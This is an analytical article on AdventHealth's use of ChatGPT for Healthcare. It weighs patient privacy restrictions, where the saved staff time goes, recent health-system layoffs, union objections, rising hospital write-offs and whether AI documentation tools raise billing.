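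Patients can ask AdventHealth not to share their information with OpenAI. HIPAA generally lets the hospital refuse, but if it agrees, it must comply. Under OpenAI's template, the hospital can't accept restrictions that affect OpenAI's use of the data, so staff would have to keep that patient's entire chart out of ChatGPT. AdventHealth would need a way to mark the chart, or other staff could paste it in without knowing about the restriction.

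The Texas laws require notice but don't give patients a veto. Holland & Knight explains that the notice lets patients decide whether to go to a different provider. That choice is realistic for someone booking a routine appointment, but it is of little use to a 77-year-old who is already hospitalized with pneumonia when the physician advisor opens her chart.

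## Who benefits from the time saved?

AdventHealth says its patients and staff benefit, but it hasn't published figures on where the saved time goes. There are no public reports of job cuts there in 2026. Some evidence from other health systems suggests that AI documentation tools have increased the amounts those systems bill insurers.

In OpenAI's customer story, Purinton gives the example of a ten-minute task cut to two, then says, "The question is how you reinvest that capacity." At 1,000 tasks a week, AdventHealth would save about 133 hours. The table shows what it could do with that time if all of it went to one use, assuming that 20 physician advisors share the reviews and work five days a week.

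| Use of the 133 hours | Result each week | Who gains first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More time with patients | 400 appointments of 20 minutes | Patients |
| Shorter working days | Each advisor finishes 80 minutes earlier | Doctors |
| More cases per worker | 4,000 more two-minute reviews | The hospital, if they bring in money |
| Fewer workers | A little over three fewer full-time jobs | The hospital's budget |

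AdventHealth can divide the saved hours among several uses, but each hour can go to only one of them. The outcome in the first row is also harder to achieve than it looks, because physician advisors don't treat patients. AdventHealth would have to move some of them to clinical shifts, or employ fewer advisors and more treating doctors.

### More time with patients

OpenAI says the deployment has given patients faster access to care and a better experience, but neither OpenAI nor AdventHealth has published waiting times or patient survey scores to support this.

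A news item beside Tuparov's article says that AdventHealth has increased primary care appointments by 60% over three years. The item doesn't attribute the increase to AI, and most of those three years came before ChatGPT for Healthcare existed. Hiring more doctors or opening more clinics could produce the same increase.

Small savings are also hard to turn into appointments. In the large JAMA study of AI scribes, clinicians saved 16 minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled appointments. A doctor with 20 visits in that time would gain 48 seconds per patient. That is enough to answer one more question, which might improve the patient's experience, but it doesn't open a slot for someone on a waiting list. To see patients sooner, the clinic would have to change its schedule, and the doctor would then lose the extra 48 seconds.

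### Shorter working days

AdventHealth's evidence for shorter workdays is an anecdote about one doctor who used to finish his notes in the evening, a habit often called "pajama time". "He was leaving work at work," Purinton said. OpenAI attributes the change to "AI-supported changes to workflows", which may not mean ChatGPT. AdventHealth also uses ambient scribes, which would be a more obvious way to help doctors finish their notes.

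In the scribe studies described earlier, after-hours work fell at some hospitals and did not change significantly at others. One doctor getting his evenings back is consistent with either result, because some people can gain a lot even when the average change is near zero.

A tool may reduce doctors' burnout without shortening their working hours. The UCSF study found that doctors can feel a scribe has saved them time even when the logs show little change. Their impressions are therefore a weak measure of minutes saved. But burnout is largely about how people experience their work, so a doctor who goes home at the same time but less exhausted has still benefited. AdventHealth could survey its doctors about burnout before and after they get a tool, include a comparison group, and report the answers separately from the timestamps.

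Doctors might not keep the time they save. A manager who sees that a doctor now finishes at five instead of six can add two patients to the afternoon.

### More cases per worker

The customer story lists "Increased capacity without additional staffing" among the results that AdventHealth's teams report. OpenAI gives no number for this, but it is the clearest description of where some of the saved time goes. The health system faces tight margins and growing demand, and existing staff can handle part of that growth if each task takes less time.

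Other health systems expect much more of this. *Innovaccer-CHIME 2030 Survey Reveals AI Will Automate Nearly Two-Thirds of Administrative Work* (Pennic, 2026) describes a survey of 73 health system leaders by the software company Innovaccer and CHIME, an association of health care technology executives. The survey suggests that by 2030 the leading systems will automate about 62% of administrative tasks and do three times the work with the same staff. If all tasks took equally long, automating 62% of them would leave 38% of the work, so the same people could handle about 2.6 times as much. The forecast of three times is roughly consistent with this, but it leaves no time for checking the AI's output. Innovaccer sells AI to hospitals, and 73 leaders is a small sample.

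The value of handling more cases depends on the type of case. An HR team that fills nursing vacancies faster helps patients, at least indirectly. A physician advisor who contests twice as many denials mostly moves money from the insurer to the hospital, though a patient can benefit if the advisor prevents a wrong coverage decision.

The work may also become more tiring. An advisor spends several minutes of a ten-minute review on routine reading. If ChatGPT does most of that reading, the advisor makes one difficult decision after another, perhaps 25 an hour instead of six.

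### Fewer workers

AdventHealth's public position is that AI isn't for cutting jobs. "AI adoption should not be about replacing people with technology," Purinton says in Tuparov's article. OpenAI's customer story makes the same point in OpenAI's words. In November 2025, according to R1's paraphrase, Purinton told R1 that AI could relieve shortages of administrative staff and let organisations move people from back offices to jobs with more patient contact. This was a hope rather than a programme with a budget or a set number of positions.

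These statements are compatible with "capacity without additional staffing" if AdventHealth keeps its current employees and hires fewer new ones. A billing department of 100 people that loses 15 in a year and replaces none of them will have 85, without any layoffs. AdventHealth would have kept its word to the people who stayed, but people who would have applied for those 15 jobs would be worse off, probably without knowing it.

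Layoff reports would miss this kind of reduction. A Fierce Healthcare (2026) tracker, with entries up to 14 October, lists no cuts at AdventHealth, although it includes some as small as nine jobs elsewhere. (It lists 132 layoffs at Adventist Health, a separate system in California.) Some entries also count vacancies, such as the 303 open positions Dartmouth Health closed in addition to laying off 124 people. A count of layoffs alone would have missed most of that reduction.

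Many other health systems have cut administrative jobs this year. *Wellstar lays off more than 700 corporate workers* (Wenk, 2026) and *Trinity Health to lay off 557 IT workers* (Hughes, 2026) report two of the larger rounds. The table lists others from Fierce Healthcare's tracker.

| Health system | Jobs cut | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wellstar | 761, corporate and administrative | Lower costs, more efficiency |
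| Trinity Health | 557, IT | Financial pressure, outsourcing |
| Stanford Health Care | 95, mostly technology | Regular review of operations |
| MaineHealth | 83, IT and analytics | Policy, reimbursement, technology, patient demand |
| HCA Healthcare (September) | Undisclosed, corporate and support | Rising costs, policy, more uninsured patients |

Closer to AdventHealth, Health First in central Florida cut 214 mostly administrative positions, about 2% of its workforce, according to WFTV's *Health First announces layoffs and ends some local programs* (2026).

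HCA and Baylor Scott & White were among the eight organisations OpenAI named at the January launch. Cass (2026), in *The 5 biggest health system layoffs in 2026*, ranked Baylor's job cuts among the five largest at health systems by late July. The cuts affect 321 jobs, mainly at Baylor's insurance arm, and Baylor attributed them to that arm's exit from Medicaid and the individual insurance market in Texas rather than to ChatGPT. About 225,000 people have those plans. In Becker's *Baylor Scott & White Health Plan to exit Medicaid, individual markets*, chief executive Pete McCanna said high turnover among these members made the business difficult, and that the state hadn't selected Baylor for Medicaid in some regions.

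KEDT (2026) notes that Baylor described the 321 jobs as "impacted", so it isn't clear how many people will be laid off. Baylor's statement, in WTAW's *Baylor Scott & White Health Insurance Is Ending Texas Medicaid*, also mentions "a limited number of other non-bedside roles", which Baylor's exit from the insurance markets may not explain.

Innovaccer, the company behind the survey of 73 leaders, is the only employer in Fierce Healthcare's tracker that attributes its layoffs to AI. It cut 340 jobs in May and said it was applying its own automation principles internally. Hospitals may have reason not to mention AI, since it would upset staff, but they also have an ordinary reason to cut costs. *Margins hit new low as hospitals brace for uninsured surge* (LaPointe, 2026) cites figures from the consultancy Kaufman Hall showing that nearly half of hospitals and health systems are losing money.

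There is little evidence on moving people to new jobs, but some of it is encouraging. Adventist Health offered new roles to 109 of the 132 people it laid off. Centra Health, in Virginia, offered them to 35 of about 90. Baylor promised to pay for retraining in clinical jobs that are hard to fill. A billing clerk could learn to register patients or explain bills fairly quickly, but would need years of training to become a nurse. To make the move to patient-facing work more credible, AdventHealth could publish how many employees have moved and whether their pay changed.

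### What have unions said?

Health workers' unions have criticised several of this year's cuts. Their arguments are about staffing and outsourcing, not ChatGPT, but they are relevant to what happens to the time saved.

UPMC, a large Pennsylvania system, announced about 200 layoffs in June, mostly outside clinical roles. Michelle Hart, a nurse practitioner and member of SEIU Healthcare Pennsylvania, said that when UPMC cuts staff, their duties often fall on nurses who already lack time for patients. She said the system had lost experienced clinicians and nurse educators in an earlier round. If a hospital cuts a discharge coordinator because AI drafts the paperwork, somebody still has to phone the nursing home. Hart's complaint suggests that a nurse will make the extra call, which a measure of time per document wouldn't show.

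Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems cutting IT jobs, coding roles* (2026) describes a dispute closer to the work AI is changing. Rochester Regional Health in New York decided to eliminate medical coding jobs at two hospitals, affecting 22 members of the Service Employees International Union. Coders translate patients' charts into billing codes for insurers. The health system said earlier changes to technology and workflows had reduced duplication. Union members objected to the layoffs and to a plan to outsource the work, and more than 1,000 people signed a petition against them.

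Unions can also bargain over where displaced workers go. At Pomona Valley Hospital in California, a nurses' union said it would enforce a contract that requires the hospital to give laid-off nurses access to open positions they qualify for.

### Why did write-offs rise despite spending on AI?

In November, *Hospitals write off $132B as AI fails to move the needle* (LaPointe, 2026) reported that US hospitals lost an estimated $132 billion last year to bad debt and final claim denials. Bad debt is money patients owe and don't pay, and a final denial is one the hospital has failed to overturn. The total rose by nearly 18%, even though hospitals spent more on billing technology.

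The estimate comes from Kodiak Solutions, which sells such technology. TechTarget's *Hospitals lost over $48B from claims denials, uncollected bills* explains that the company's earlier analysis, from March, pooled billing data from hospitals and doctors that use its platform. The roughly 2,300 hospitals in that group lost more than $48 billion in 2025, up from $38.6 billion, according to Kodiak Solutions' *Healthcare Provider Organizations Saw Net Revenue Losses From Final Denials*. The November figure covers hospitals collectively, so it probably involves some extrapolation, and the two totals aren't directly comparable.

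Neither figure shows that AI failed, because losses might have risen faster without it. Testing that would require comparing hospitals that bought AI with similar ones that didn't. Kodiak blames insurers for much of the increase in March's figures. Fierce Healthcare's *Despite better cash flow, providers missed out on more revenue in 2025* quotes Kodiak vice president Matt Szaflarski as saying that insurers now pay simple claims faster but more often ask hospitals to prove that care was medically necessary. AdventHealth's physician advisors provide that proof, so they may spend some of the time they save on a growing number of disputes.

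Patients also paid a smaller share of what they owed. Insured patients were responsible for 6.8% of their bills in 2024 and paid 45.1% of that share. In 2025 they were responsible for 7.3% and paid 42.4%. On $10,000 of bills, the hospital would have collected about $307 from patients in 2024 and $310 in 2025. The unpaid amount would have risen from about $373 to $420, and better letters to insurers can't do much to reduce it.

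The losses are from 2025, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Healthcare, so they aren't evidence about AdventHealth's deployment either way.

### Does AI documentation raise bills?

AI scribes probably increase billing at some hospitals. US doctors bill most clinic visits by complexity, and Level 5 is the highest and best-paid level. An AI scribe may record a problem that the doctor discussed but wouldn't have bothered to write down, and the extra detail can justify a higher level.

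In its October report, the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates health technology, gave the example of a health system that introduced an AI scribe. Level 5 visits then rose by 5% and Level 4 visits by established patients rose by 7%, according to Pennic (2026), in *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste*. Billing increased by an average of $1,004 a month per doctor, or about $12,000 a year. This figure comes from one system (Bruce, 2026, *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*), so it isn't a forecast for AdventHealth.

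*Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) reports a larger estimate from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers. The association attributes $942 million in extra costs for similar care to hospitals' AI coding tools. It found that hospitals were classifying more inpatient stays as medically complex. Razia Hashmi, its vice president of clinical affairs, asked why two similar hospitals with similar patients should differ. She accepted that correct coding might explain some of the difference but thought upcoding, or billing for more complex care than the patient received, was more likely.

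Insurers have an interest in that conclusion. A hospital that used to leave out real diagnoses would also diverge from its neighbour once it started recording them. Auditors could help settle the question by checking a random sample of the cases newly coded as complex against the patients' charts. If the patients had the extra conditions, the old bills were too low.

When better documentation leads to higher billing, someone pays the difference, even if the coding is accurate. If it adds $50 to the rate for a visit, a Medicare patient who owes 20% of the rate pays $10 more for the same care. Employers and workers may also pay more through higher premiums.

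PHTI had warned about this in April in *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026), which drew on a January workshop with leaders from hospitals, insurers, technology companies and government. According to Fierce Healthcare's *AI speeds up prior auth, coding while driving higher costs*, organisations said that AI could reduce the burden of prior authorization and billing but also reported more transactions and higher costs. The workshop gathered informed opinions and didn't measure spending, but both hospitals and insurers took part, so this wasn't only one side's complaint about the other.

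### Why administrative AI spreads first

PHTI's October report suggests that payment incentives explain where hospitals have used AI so far. Most US health care runs on fee-for-service payment, in which a hospital earns money for each visit, test or stay, so a tool that helps it bill more or win more disputes can pay for itself. Clinical AI is harder to adopt. *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care* (Owens, 2026) lists the obstacles PHTI identified, including weak standards of evidence, unclear liability and no way to pay for clinical work done by software.

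PHTI's executive director, Caroline Pearson, told Owens that administrative uses "are not regulated" and can make money for those who adopt them. The first claim is too strong, since HIPAA applies to a payment review as much as to a diagnosis. But the FDA doesn't review billing software, and a hospital doesn't need an insurer's agreement to use it.

AdventHealth's deployment fits this pattern. Its best-documented use is in payment reviews, while patient access and clinical decision support are still plans. Payment reviews are also repetitive and easy to time, so AdventHealth may not have chosen them mainly for the money.

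The test of who benefits will come when a clinical use would reduce AdventHealth's revenue. In Tuparov's article, Purinton predicts that AI will help patients manage colds, mild allergies and upset stomachs at home. That would be convenient for patients and would free appointments for sicker people. But under fee-for-service, AdventHealth would lose a payment each time a patient stayed home, unless someone else took the appointment.

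Other payment systems would change the incentive. If an insurer paid AdventHealth a fixed amount per patient per year, AdventHealth would keep the money it saved by avoiding a visit. PHTI thinks such payments don't do enough to cover the initial cost of redesigning clinical work. It sees more promise in paying for better outcomes, though it concludes that no single payment model suits every use.

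Adding a fee for each use of AI could be expensive. If a hospital could charge $5 each time software checked on a patient with heart failure, daily checks would cost $1,825 a year per patient, whether or not they kept the patient out of hospital.
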